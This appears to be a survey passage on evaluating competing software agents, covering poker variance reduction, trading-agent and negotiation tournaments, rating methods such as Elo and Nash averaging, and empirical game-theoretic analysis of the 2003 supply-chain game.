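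*The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes a contest in which two programs played a match of 1,000 hands, then replayed it with the same cards and their seats reversed, so that each program got the cards its opponent had held. The organisers reset the programs after each match to clear any memory of the cards. In the larger of the two tournaments, each pair of programs played 20 of these double matches, all with different cards, and the spread of the 20 results gave a direct estimate of the error. The winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up by 0.051 small bets a hand, with an error of 0.017.

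The estimate is reliable only if the cards differ from one double match to the next. In 2016 the organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition ran extra matches to separate the top four programs, but used random seeds in a format that the dealing program did not expect. Waugh (2016) told the entrants in *ACPC 2016* that every extra match had therefore used the same sequence of cards, which left an "effective sample size of two" between the top programs. Someone in the community noticed, and the organisers withdrew the result, ran new matches and published a corrected ranking.

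### Subtracting luck from each hand

Duplicate deals are of limited use when programs play against people, because a person's memory can't be reset between matches. In 2015, four poker professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over 13 days. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to learn more about players' skill from each poker hand. The method subtracts an estimate of the luck from the actual result. Suppose one card is still to come. There is a ¼ chance that it helps the player and makes their position worth 90 chips. Otherwise, the position is worth −10. Before the card, the position is therefore worth ¼ × 90 + ¾ × (−10) = 15. If the helpful card arrives and the player wins 100, AIVAT subtracts the 75 chips that the card added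 (90 − 15) and records 25. If the card doesn't help and the player loses 10, AIVAT adds back the 25 chips that the card took away and records 15. This reduces the gap between the two results from 110 chips to 10.

The values of 90 and −10 are only estimates, but errors in them do not favour either player. The correction is −75 a quarter of the time and +25 the rest of the time, so it averages zero, as it would with any other pair of values. With poor estimates, the correction removes less noise.

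Earlier methods corrected for the luck of the cards. AIVAT extends this correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs with probability ⅓ in some situation, its decision to bluff is a chance event with known odds, much like the deal of a card. AIVAT also averages over the other hands the program could have held, because an opponent who cannot see its cards would have acted the same way.

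Burch's group applied this to 44,852 hands that their program DeepStack played against 33 professionals. DeepStack's raw win rate was 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, and its adjusted rate was 486 ± 40, both with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The group report an 85 per cent lower standard deviation, equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands, though these two intervals imply a factor closer to 30.

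The gain is easier to see for individual opponents. Against Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack lost 87 ± 753 on the raw count but won 411 ± 138 after adjustment. In a separate series of 28 short tournaments, it won 14 and lost 14, but its chance of winning, estimated with AIVAT, was 59 ± 1.8 per cent.

An adjustment that can turn a loss into a win needs safeguards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that choosing the value estimates after seeing the results can produce impossible or contradictory findings. Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and a group of professionals, and tuned the estimates to make the adjusted scores as consistent as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win by more than 2,000 units a hand, which is impossible because one player's gain in poker is another's loss.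 Even 100 units a hand would be an immense win rate. When they tuned the estimates to favor a particular verdict instead, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won and, from the same hands, that it had lost.

They conclude that evaluators must set the value estimates before seeing the data. Wellman's group at least fitted the 2001 client correction to the seeding round rather than the final.

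### Near ties and language-model agents

The top scores in SCML's 2025 OneShot track were even closer than those in the 2001 final. According to ANAC, CautiousOneShotAgent, the 2024 winner, scored 1.0915 but was not eligible for a rank. The next three agents scored 1.0896, 1.0895 and 1.0892. The organisers declared a three-way tie and gave each team €300, which seems sensible, but neither the results page nor the report by Aydoğan and colleagues gives a standard error or the margin within which scores count as tied.

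ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results*, a OneShot table that does report the spread, suggests that such gaps mean little. On its different scale, the top two of 21 agents scored 10,575 and 10,551. Each had a standard deviation of about 850 over 380 entries, so the difference of 24 has a standard error of roughly 60. Even after 3,800 simulations, the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

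Researchers have begun to use AIVAT for language-model agents. *PokerSkill* (2026) evaluates such agents over 5,000 hands and estimates that the result is as precise as one from about 150,000 hands without the adjustment. The calculation uses the opponent's known, near-equilibrium strategy, so the evaluators don't need to know how likely the language model was to choose each action.

Few other games offer so much structure. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest in which language-model agents dealt with a variety of partners in natural language. A conversation has no deck with known odds, and valuing every sentence an agent might have said instead is hardly practical. Evaluators of such games have to rely mostly on repetition, and they need to vary the partners and scenarios. A hundred runs of one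 scenario with the same partners would measure the model's own randomness quite precisely, but they would be little better for judging its general skill than the 2016 poker matches that all used the same cards.

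## Why does the ranking depend on who else enters?

The winner in 2001, livingagents, relied on its rivals to keep hotel prices down, and might have finished last against different opponents. More games could therefore have settled which of the eight finalists scored best against the other seven, but not which was the best travel agent.

### An agent that stopped watching

livingagents came from living systems AG, a German software company. Fritschi and Dorer (2002), in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Successful TAC Participation*, explain that they designed its strategy around a rule change. In 2000 air fares were as likely to fall as to rise, so an agent lost nothing on average by waiting to see what hotels would cost. In 2001 the organisers made fares drift upwards, and waiting became expensive.

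The agent therefore decided almost everything at the start. It read the opening air fares and assumed each hotel room would cost its average price from earlier rounds. For each client it compared all 20 combinations of arrival day, departure day and hotel, and picked the most profitable. It bought the flights at once and bid $1,001 for every room it needed. After that it ignored the flight and hotel auctions and traded only event tickets.

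ATTac, the runner-up, did nearly the opposite. Every minute it predicted a range of closing prices for each hotel auction still open, calculated how much a room would add to its expected score, and bid that amount. It delayed buying a flight if its travel plans might still change. It bought spare rooms in case the ones it planned to use became too expensive, and some of these turned out to be useless to its clients.

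Bidding $1,001 was less risky than it sounds because all winners paid the sixteenth-highest bid. With eight clients, livingagents could account for at most eight of the bids for a given hotel and night, so its bids never set the price. Most of the agents that did set it watched the auctions and switched to other rooms when one became expensive. Wellman and colleagues argue that this kept prices lower and steadier for every agent, including livingagents, which did not watch the auctions. The average price of a room in the better hotel on the third night fell from $174 in the seeding round to $86 in the final.

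Fritschi and Dorer, who designed the strategy, recognized that its success depended on the other entrants. They say it did less well in the qualifying rounds, where weaker teams pushed hotel prices up, and would most likely have failed completely in the 2000 competition.

Stone and colleagues, who built ATTac, tested this with EarlyBidder, an imitation of livingagents. They ran one EarlyBidder against seven ATTacs, and seven EarlyBidders against one ATTac.

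| Field | Games | EarlyBidder's average | ATTac's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 EarlyBidder, 7 ATTacs | 197 | 2,869 | 2,494 to 2,614, depending on the version |
| 7 EarlyBidders, 1 ATTac | 27 | −4,880 | 2,431 |

The seven copies gave their clients trips worth almost 1,000 points more per game than ATTac's, but each copy spent about 14,750, while ATTac spent about 6,480. When several copies bid on the same hotel for the same night, together they can place all sixteen of the highest bids, and then everyone pays $1,001. Wellman and colleagues expected the same problem with eight copies of livingagents.

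A lone EarlyBidder is less certain to keep succeeding. The ATTacs in that experiment could not update their price predictions, and Stone and colleagues suspect that ATTacs able to do so would have stopped it from succeeding. In another experiment, eight different agents played each other for several hundred games, and those that used price data kept retraining on the results. EarlyBidder led at first but finished third, about 50 points a game behind the best version of ATTac and nearly level with another.

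Neither strategy is always better, because early bidding, like high bidding in 2000, does well when few agents use it and very badly when most do. Wellman and colleagues thought some mix of the two strategies would be in balance but left open whether the 2001 finalists were close to it.

### The program that waited

A simpler market had produced a similar winner in 1990. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and a trade occurs when someone accepts a price. According to the documentation for the Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the New York Stock Exchange uses this kind of auction. The institute invited people to submit trading programs and offered prizes proportional to the programs' profits.

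In *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer compared 30 of the programs. Some forecast prices statistically or used learning algorithms, but Todd Kaplan's winning program, a simple rule of thumb, earned significantly more than any of these. *BSE* (2018), which describes a simulated stock exchange, reports that Kaplan's program did nothing for most of the session, then stepped in and took the deal when the best offers to buy and sell had moved close together or the market was about to close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) adds that the runner-up worked in a remarkably similar way.

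A program like this relies on others to make offers and so discover roughly what the goods are worth, which is why Stone and colleagues call both Kaplan's program and livingagents parasites. The Santa Fe entrants were good at finding that value. In *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*, Rust, Miller and Palmer report that prices typically settled near the level where supply meets demand, and that traders achieved nearly 100 per cent of the possible gains.

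Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, simulated markets of ten buyers and ten sellers to see what happens when waiting becomes common. Each trader either waited, as Kaplan's program did, or used one of two strategies that actively made offers. Prices settled at the competitive level when fewer than half of the traders waited. When half or more waited, prices did not settle there, and the market collapsed unless the waiting traders were split evenly between buyers and sellers. If everyone waits, nobody makes an offer and there is no trade.

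Early bidders do worse when there are many of them, which gives some a reason to change strategy. Waiting traders had no such reason in this market, because they earned more than the active ones in every mixture that Posada and López-Paredes tried, even as they damaged the market. When the researchers let traders with below-average profits copy whichever strategy had just earned the most, the market filled up with waiting traders, and prices never settled. Traders who chose by their own past results, without seeing anyone else's, did better as a group. With symmetric supply and demand, the spread of prices after 15 periods was 2.2 per cent of the competitive price for these traders and 5.7 per cent for the imitators.

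Copying last year's winner is of course what many entrants in an open competition do.

### A duplicate can decide the winner

The mix of strategies in a competition can change the ranking even if no agent changes how it plays. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. Each agent wins one match and loses one, so all three average 0.

Now somebody enters a second copy of B, and the two copies draw with each other.

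| Agent | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 and +1 against the Bs, −1 against C | +1/3 |
| Each B | −1 against A, +1 against C, 0 against the other B | 0 |
| C | +1 against A, −1 and −1 against the Bs | −1/3 |

A now wins the tournament and C comes last, though neither agent has changed. With nine copies of B, A would average +0.8 and C −0.8. The copies help A, which beats B, but not B itself. An entrant could therefore collude by entering weak copies to help a stronger agent.

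Duplicates can arise unintentionally when teams borrow code, and a university course that sets the competition as an assignment could produce many near-identical agents.

Real results can be nearly as sensitive to who enters. In the 2011 negotiation final, HardHeaded, a fairly simple agent that concedes little, finished ahead of Gahboninho, which had won the qualifying round. Baarslag and colleagues list what each finalist earned on average against each of the others. Their figures give HardHeaded an overall average of 0.749 and Gahboninho 0.739. But against the other six finalists, Gahboninho did better, averaging 0.767 to HardHeaded's 0.756. HardHeaded led overall because it earned 0.706 when the two met, while Gahboninho earned only 0.574.

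Gahboninho did especially well against an agent called TheNegotiator. HardHeaded won the final, but with two more copies of TheNegotiator in it, Gahboninho would have won with an average score of 0.758 to HardHeaded's 0.756. Baarslag and colleagues give a similar explanation for Gahboninho's win in the qualifying round, which had more weak agents for it to exploit.

### Turning results into a ranking

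The plain average over a round robin, which ANAC used in 2011, gives every entry the same weight. This is reasonable if the entries resemble the opponents an agent will meet later. Entrants can also check the arithmetic themselves.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, give each player a single number. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score in a match is

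1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. Elo copes well with players who have met different opponents, but it assumes that strength lies on one scale, so that if A is stronger than B and B than C, A must be stronger than C. With the second copy of B in the field, the ratings that fit the results best put A about 92 points above the Bs and C about 92 below them. The formula then predicts that A will score 0.74 against C, an opponent that has beaten it every time.

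Researchers at DeepMind proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to deal with duplicates. It treats the choice of agent as a game of its own. Two players each pick an agent from the field, and the agents' match result is their payoff. The method finds an equilibrium of this game and rates every agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture, where *p*ⱼ is the probability of picking agent *j*:

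rating of agent *i* = sum over all *j* of *p*ⱼ × (*i*'s result against *j*)

If there are several equilibria, it takes the one that spreads the probability most evenly. In the example with three agents, each gets a probability of ⅓. When a second B enters, the two copies share B's third and get ⅙ each. A's rating is then

⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0,

just as before, and so are the others. Adding more copies only divides the same third into smaller parts.

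Another DeepMind group introduced alpha-Rank in 2019. It models a population whose members all use the same agent. Occasionally one member tries another agent, and if that agent does better, the whole population tends to switch to it. The method ranks agents by the share of time the population spends using each. It works for games with many players and doesn't require an equilibrium, but the ranking depends on how the population is assumed to change, and copies of an agent can affect it. In the example, a population using C can switch to either copy of B, so it leaves C twice as fast as it would with only one copy.

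The table gives each method's verdict on the field with two Bs. Without the duplicate, all four methods rate the three agents equally.

| Method | A | Each B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin average | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Elo, relative to B | +92 | 0 | −92 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alpha-Rank, if the better agent always takes over | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Voting-based methods treat each scenario or test as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with an election rule. They ignore how large the differences between scores are, which helps when scores from different scenarios aren't comparable but loses information when they are. HardHeaded had the highest score in only three of the eight scenarios of the 2011 final and won partly because its margins in those three were large. Adding copies of a losing agent can change the winner under the Borda count, which awards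 points for each place, but not under some other rules, such as ranked pairs.

Baarslag and colleagues considered a related change for ANAC, scoring agents by how many negotiations they won instead of by their average payoff. They warned that this would reward spite. If a deal loses value over time, an agent could stall and reduce its own payoff because the delay would reduce its opponent's payoff more.

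Nash averaging was built for contests between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in negotiation and trading both parties can gain. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed deviation ratings, which extend the protection against copies to such games and to those with more than two players. The method uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator assigns each player a strategy and no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed one instead. An agent's rating is what a player would gain, or usually lose, by committing to that agent. Many such equilibria can exist, so the method selects the one that minimizes the largest gain, then the next largest, and so on. In the A, B and C example, every agent again gets 0.

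### Objections to equilibrium ratings

A result of 0 for everyone describes the example fairly, but it gives an organiser little help in deciding who wins the prize. Rating methods of this kind often leave a group of agents tied at the top.

Small errors in match results can also change equilibrium ratings sharply. Suppose agent X beats Y by 0.01, X beats Z by 1, and Y beats Z by 0.1. Nobody beats X, so the equilibrium consists of X alone, and Z is rated by its result against X, at −1. If a few unlucky games make Y appear to beat X by 0.01, the equilibrium becomes Y alone and Z's rating rises to −0.1, even though Z did not play in the match that changed. A round-robin average would have left Z's rating unchanged and moved those of X and Y by 0.01 each. Evaluators who use equilibrium ratings therefore need very precise estimates of the match results, which can take many games, as in the 2001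 travel game.

The protection against duplicates covers exact copies, but not agents that have the same code and slightly different settings. It is less clear how much many such near-copies can affect the ranking.

A more basic problem is that nobody may ever meet an equilibrium field. An equilibrium mixture can give no weight to most of the agents people actually use. Someone entering an agent in the 2001 final needed to know how it would do against seven mostly adaptive rivals, and livingagents was an excellent choice against that field. Its failure against copies of itself would matter to someone planning to sell it to many travel agencies. The first person can use an average over a stated field, which is probably the better default as long as evaluators also publish the results against each opponent so that others can weight them differently.

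### Which negotiators held up when agents could switch

Baarslag and colleagues asked what would have happened to the 2011 finalists if the entrants had been free to swap agents. They used empirical game-theoretic analysis. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes this method as combining simulation with the logic of game theory.

The researchers needed few simulations because an agent's score is its average over separate two-party negotiations. A table of 64 results, covering each of the eight strategies against every strategy including itself, is therefore enough to determine the outcome of any tournament between them. The tournament had skipped negotiations between copies of the same agent, so the researchers ran those afterwards. With eight places and eight strategies, there are 6,435 possible line-ups. Starting from each one, they found the entrant that would gain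 most by changing strategy while the others kept theirs, made that change, and repeated the process until no entrant could gain or the line-ups began to cycle.

They first allowed only the top three strategies, HardHeaded, Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011. Everyone ended up using Gahboninho from 92 per cent of the starting line-ups. An agent facing seven Gahboninhos earns 0.713 by also using Gahboninho, compared with 0.706 for HardHeaded and 0.634 for IAMhaggler2011, so it has no reason to switch.

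The result changed slightly when all eight strategies were available. An agent called Nice Tit-for-Tat earns 0.716 against Gahboninho, so one entrant does a little better by switching to it. Seven Gahboninhos and one Nice Tit-for-Tat form an equilibrium, which the process reached from 37 per cent of the starting line-ups. The other 63 per cent led to a cycle in which the entrants using HardHeaded scored highest in every line-up.

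Gahboninho held up because it first tests whether its opponent adapts, then concedes less if it does and more if it doesn't. HardHeaded relies on its opponent to concede. In the largest scenario, a negotiation over energy with few deals that suited both sides, two HardHeaded agents never reached agreement and both scored zero. The only equilibrium there had seven Gahboninho agents and one HardHeaded agent, and the HardHeaded agent won the tournament.

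The result was different again in a negotiation over groceries, where many possible deals were poor for both parties and agents had to search for good ones. From 54 per cent of the starting line-ups, all eight entrants ended up using IAMhaggler2011, a more cooperative agent that had finished third in the real final. The results therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the organisers choose, as well as on who enters.

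The analysis covers only strategies that already existed in 2011, so a new agent designed to exploit Gahboninho could upset it. It also assumes that entrants want a high score, when many of them want to win. The version with three strategies had a second, rarer equilibrium with six HardHeadeds and two IAMhaggler2011s. By the published figures, the HardHeadeds earn about 0.672 each and the IAMhagglers 0.635. An IAMhaggler that switched to HardHeaded would fall to 0.624, so an entrant that wants a high score would not switch. But the switch would also lower the other HardHeadeds to 0.624, moving the entrant from joint last place to joint first.

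## How did a pricing rule distort the first supply-chain tournament?

TAC's first supply-chain tournament, in 2003, was an early test of empirical game-theoretic analysis. The organisers' pricing rule made parts cheapest on the first day of the game, and most of the successful entrants noticed. In one heat of the second semifinal, six agents lost an average of $17.5 million a game, apparently because they had all bought too much at the start.

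### Half price on day 0

A game lasted 220 simulated days, numbered from 0, and six manufacturers bought parts from eight suppliers. Each supplier set its prices by how much of its capacity was still free. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give a formula that amounts to

price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity ÷ nominal capacity).

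Both capacities cover the days from the request to the delivery date. Nominal capacity is 500 units a day for each component, and free capacity is what remains after the supplier's existing orders.

Suppose a part has a base price of $100 and an agent wants it delivered in 30 days. The supplier's nominal capacity for that period is 30 × 500 = 15,000 units.

| Units already booked | Free capacity | Price |
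|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | $50 |
| 6,000 | 9,000 | $70 |
| 15,000 | 0 | $100 |

Free capacity cannot exceed nominal capacity, so the price never falls below half the base price. On day 0 the suppliers have no orders, so they charge half price for every delivery date up to the end of the game. WhiteBear, which bought all its parts on day 0 in the 2003 final, paid exactly half the base price on average.

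At that price, a manufacturer was almost certain to make money on any computer it sold. The parts for one model had a combined base price of $1,850 but cost $925 on day 0. The most a customer would pay for the finished computer varied at random between about $1,390 and $2,310. Storage was also free under the 2003 rules, so an agent could order most of a year's parts at once and keep them until it needed them.

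Early buying also hurt agents that bought later. Pardoe and Stone (2004) explain in *TacTex-03* that large first-day orders tied up suppliers' capacity and drove up later prices, which pushed other agents towards the same strategy.

The strategy became risky when every agent adopted it. Agents had to order parts before they knew how many customers there would be, and leftover parts were worthless at the end of the game. If demand turned out to be low, the six agents undercut each other to sell computers whose parts they had already paid for. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004), by the team that built the agent MinneTAC, describes a game with about 99 customer requests a day in which each of the six agents lost between $10 million and $40 million. In another game, with about 300 requests a day, each made between $8 million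 and $31 million.

Luck also mattered more. Suppliers dealt with the first day's requests in random order, and an agent whose requests came late might get its memory cards months after its processors. A computer needed four kinds of part, so one missing kind could stop production. In high-demand games, Ketter and colleagues found that an agent's results correlated with the offers it received on the first day.

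### How early buying spread

Twenty agents took part in 2003. Estelle and colleagues, the University of Michigan team behind Deep Maize, used the game logs to identify TacTex, from the University of Texas, as the first agent to place very large day-0 orders. In its first qualifying game, in June, TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component, or 16 days of that supplier's nominal output. It finished first in the qualifying round.

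Pardoe and Stone, who designed TacTex, later had it send each supplier five requests per component, for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units. These requests did not commit TacTex to buying anything. When the suppliers replied the next day, it could also see the first customer requests, and it accepted only as many parts as it then expected to use. This removed some of the risk of ordering before seeing any demand, though demand could still drift far from its starting level.

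During the first seeding round in July, several other successful agents began ordering heavily on day 0 and buying little afterwards. Nobody mentioned this strategy on the competition's message boards, possibly because the teams realised how valuable it was. By the second seeding round most agents were using it, including all nine that finished ahead of Deep Maize.

The Michigan team had seen the opportunity in the rules before the tournament but held back from using it in the preliminary rounds to avoid encouraging others. They had particular reason to dislike early buying because the main strength of their agent, Deep Maize, was forecasting demand and adjusting its purchases during the game, and a forecast is of little use to an agent that has already bought everything.

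### An order that no supplier could fill

The night before the second semifinal, the Deep Maize team switched on a strategy designed to stop the other agents from buying early. On day 0, Deep Maize would ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, for delivery by day 30. At 500 units a day, 85,000 units would take 170 days to produce.

A supplier that couldn't deliver a full order on time offered the agent a choice between part of the order on time and all of it later. For Deep Maize's request, the choice was between at most 14,000 units on time and the full quantity on day 172. The supplier then reserved the capacity until the agent replied the next day, so any request it considered after Deep Maize's got either a delivery date late in the game or no useful offer. Deep Maize accepted the smaller offer and rejected the larger one, which freed the capacity, but by then day 0 was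 over and the best prices were gone. In the final, Deep Maize itself paid 77 per cent of the base price for the parts it bought on days 1 and 2.

The game's designers had foreseen false orders of this kind. Under their rules, a supplier gave lower priority to later requests from agents that had refused its offers. The penalty did little to deter Deep Maize because it applied only after day 0. By then most of its rivals would have stopped buying in bulk, so being served last would do it little harm.

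The effect was visible within hours. During one of the first games, someone in the tournament's chatroom asked "why we can't get hard disks?"

The table below shows results reported by Estelle and colleagues. The third column gives the average number of units of each component that the six agents together ordered from each supplier at the start of a game.

| Heat | Deep Maize | Units ordered at the start | Average profit per agent | Games |
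|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 1, heat 1 | absent | 59,390 | $2.97M | 9 |
| Semifinal 1, heat 2 | present, not preempting | 46,989 | −$3.05M | 9 |
| Semifinal 2, heat 1 | preempting | 27,377 | $7.02M | 8 |
| Semifinal 2, heat 2 | absent | 70,744 | −$17.51M | 9 |
| Final | preempting | 27,172 | $4.05M | 16 |

In the heat where agents lost an average of $17.51 million each, early orders took up 64 per cent of the suppliers' nominal capacity for the whole game. In the games counted as preemptive, where Deep Maize tried to block these orders, they took up about 25 per cent. Some remained because suppliers took requests in random order, so some got in ahead of the blocking one, and because network problems prevented Deep Maize from preempting in three of those games.

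Deep Maize finished second in the final. The winner, RedAgent, was flexible enough to buy parts throughout the game and coped well with the blocking.

These are very few games for such a noisy competition. Across all the heats, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million in games with preemption and a loss of $4.02 million in games without it, but the difference was only marginally significant. Adjusting for customer demand changed the averages to a profit of $5.20 million and a loss of $1.41 million. Preemption seemed to help when demand was low and hurt when it was very high, which makes sense if it mainly kept agents from stocking up.

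The contrast between the two heats of the second semifinal probably overstates the effect of Deep Maize's preempting, because the heats also had different entrants. TacTex, Botticelli and UMBCTAC, which had all bought heavily on day 0 in the seeding rounds, all played in the heat that lost money. Deep Maize's heat included RedAgent and PackaTAC, which relied less on day-0 orders. The first semifinal does suggest that Deep Maize's presence alone didn't help, because Deep Maize played there without preempting and its heat did worse than the other.

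### The analysis, step by step

The tournament agents differed in many ways, so the Michigan team could not isolate the effect of early buying from the results. The team therefore built a smaller game in which early buying was the only difference between agents.

The team made two versions of Deep Maize. The aggressive version ordered large quantities from every supplier on day 0, while the baseline version treated day 0 like any other day. The game's six places are interchangeable, so a strategy profile is the number of aggressive agents, from none to six, which gives seven profiles. Putting a preemptive agent in one place leaves five to fill, which gives six more profiles.

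The team simulated every profile, running at least 30 games for each. At about an hour a game, those 13 profiles alone would take more than two weeks on a single server.

For each profile, they averaged the profits of the aggressive agents and the baseline agents separately, and adjusted both for demand. The resulting payoff table is called the empirical game.

**Solving the empirical game.** This means looking for profiles in which no agent would gain by switching. Write *a*(*k*) for an aggressive agent's profit when *k* agents are aggressive, and *b*(*k*) for a baseline agent's. An aggressive agent that switches leaves *k* − 1 aggressive agents behind, and a baseline agent that switches makes *k* + 1. The profile is therefore an equilibrium if

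*a*(*k*) ≥ *b*(*k* − 1) and *b*(*k*) ≥ *a*(*k* + 1).

Here is part of such a table, with invented profits in $ million.

| Aggressive agents | Profit of each aggressive agent | Profit of each baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −7 |
| 4 | −4 | −9 |
| 5 | −10 | −5 |

Four aggressive agents form an equilibrium with the remaining baseline agents, because no agent can gain by switching strategy, although they all lose money. An aggressive agent that switched would go from −4 to −7, and a baseline agent that switched would go from −9 to −10. With only three aggressive agents, a baseline agent can improve from −7 to −4 by becoming aggressive. With five, an aggressive agent can improve from −10 to −9 by switching to the baseline strategy.

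The team also looked for equilibria in which all six agents use the same mixed strategy and are aggressive with probability *p*. The number *j* of aggressive agents among an agent's five opponents then follows a binomial distribution. In equilibrium the two strategies must pay equally well on average:

sum over *j* from 0 to 5 of C(5, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*) × [*a*(*j* + 1) − *b*(*j*)] = 0,

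where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the five opponents.

In the real data, each additional aggressive agent lowered the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average. The only pure-strategy equilibrium had four aggressive agents and two baseline agents. In the only symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium, each agent was aggressive with probability 0.82 and had an expected loss of $9.59 million. That equilibrium had 4.92 aggressive agents on average, which lowered combined profit by about $103 million, or $17 million per agent. By this rough calculation, six baseline agents would have made about $7.5 million each.

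With a preemptive agent in the game, the choice between the two strategies hardly mattered. Whatever mixture the other agents shared, any one of them could gain at most $0.97 million by switching, compared with $10.6 million when nobody preempted. There were two symmetric mixed equilibria. These agents played the aggressive strategy with probability 0.03 in the first and 0.99 in the second, and expected profits were $5.92 million and $7.01 million respectively.

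Like the tournament results, the analysis therefore suggests that an agent trying to block its rivals' purchases could leave those rivals better off. When the team let every agent choose among all three strategies, one to three agents preempted in the pure-strategy equilibria, where no agent randomizes. In the mixed equilibrium the team found, agents preempted with probability 0.58.

The dollar amounts need some caution because both versions were Deep Maize, an agent designed for steady buying and perhaps unusually bad at handling a year's stock. In the tournament, agents in one heat with heavy early orders and no preemption still made a profit on average. The direction of the incentive is better supported, since entrants with quite different agents had also moved towards early buying.

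### Raising the price of storage

The organisers accepted that the rule was a flaw. It drew attention away from the problems the game was meant to pose, such as scheduling a factory and adjusting stock to new information. Even Deep Maize, which specialised in buying throughout the game, got about half its parts through special day-0 requests. Kiekintveld and colleagues suspected that other teams had put less work into buying on later days because day 0 mattered so much.

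For 2004 the organisers changed how suppliers set prices, divided the customer market into segments and introduced storage charges. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that agents kept buying heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised storage charges fivefold for the remaining rounds. Even so, day-0 orders in games without blocking were 14 per cent higher than in 2003.

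Blocking also returned in a new form. Deep Maize's version no longer worked because suppliers now charged high prices for partial deliveries. The 2004 winner, FreeAgent, blocked only the cheaper parts and bought its processors on day 0 like everyone else. Processors made up about half the cost of a computer's parts, so after buying them cheaply, FreeAgent could afford to pay more for the other parts later.

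Deep Maize was one of the agents that suffered. It bought 90 per cent of its processors on day 0, couldn't get enough of the other parts at prices it would accept, and ended games with an average of about 12,000 unsold processors. It finished fifth of six and lost $5.12 million a game. Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04, which finished second and third, had a backup plan and ordered again in bulk the next day, when most of the capacity was free.

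To find out whether a higher storage charge could have worked, Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated how entrants would respond to different charges. They let six copies of Deep Maize choose from six sizes of day-0 order, ranging from nothing to one and a half times the agent's usual order. They searched for stable combinations of these choices under annual storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 per cent. The search took 2,670 games over six months and covered only about a tenth of the possible combinations.

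Higher charges did reduce early buying. At 100 per cent, the average level in the 2004 tournament, the model predicted that day-0 orders would total 3 to 4.5 times one agent's usual order. A total of 3 took up about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. The researchers wanted a total below 2, and extending the trend in a straight line suggested a charge of 320 per cent would achieve it. When they simulated that charge, the predicted total was still 2.7 to 3.3, and the agents almost always lost money.

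In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) developed this into a general method for choosing the rules of a game. The designer simulates each setting of a rule, finds the equilibria it produces, and picks the setting whose equilibria are best. The organisers could have used it to discover that they were adjusting the wrong rule, but the simulations took too long to finish before the 2004 finals.

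The organisers made deeper changes to the suppliers in 2005. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes the later rules, under which suppliers hold back about half of their future capacity for later customers. Suppliers also compare the quantity each agent requests with the quantity it orders. If an agent turns down too many offers, they later charge it higher prices and sell it fewer parts.

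Collins and two colleagues conclude from years of games involving 75 teams that entrants can no longer manipulate the game in ways that defeat its purpose, although they can still mislead rivals about prices. Two of the three, Collins and Sadeh, had helped design the game, and all three had entered agents in it, so they weren't neutral judges. But the Michigan team, which had exposed the original problem, agreed that day-0 buying seemed far less important after 2005.

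### Limits of the method

An empirical game covers only the strategies somebody thought to include, and the 2003 study shows how much this matters. Four aggressive and two baseline agents were in equilibrium when those were the only two strategies. Once preemption was available, every equilibrium in which agents did not randomize included a preemptor, so at least one of the six agents could have gained by switching to preemption. The team's table would not have pointed to this strategy if they had not already invented it.

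Adding strategies quickly becomes expensive. Six players choosing among *S* strategies can form

C(*S* + 5, 6)

different profiles, which is 7 for two strategies, 28 for three and 462 for six. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, faced this problem when they compared six complete agents from the 2005 tournament instead of variants of one. They assigned strategies to pairs of agents, which turned six players into three and 462 profiles into 56. They still needed 2,110 valid games, each of which took more than seven processor-hours.

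An equilibrium analysis gave sharply different results from the 2005 tournament. TacTex won the tournament, but the equilibrium used it with a probability of only 0.11. PhantAgent, which was eliminated in the semifinals, had a probability of 0.40, and Mertacor, which finished third, had 0.38.

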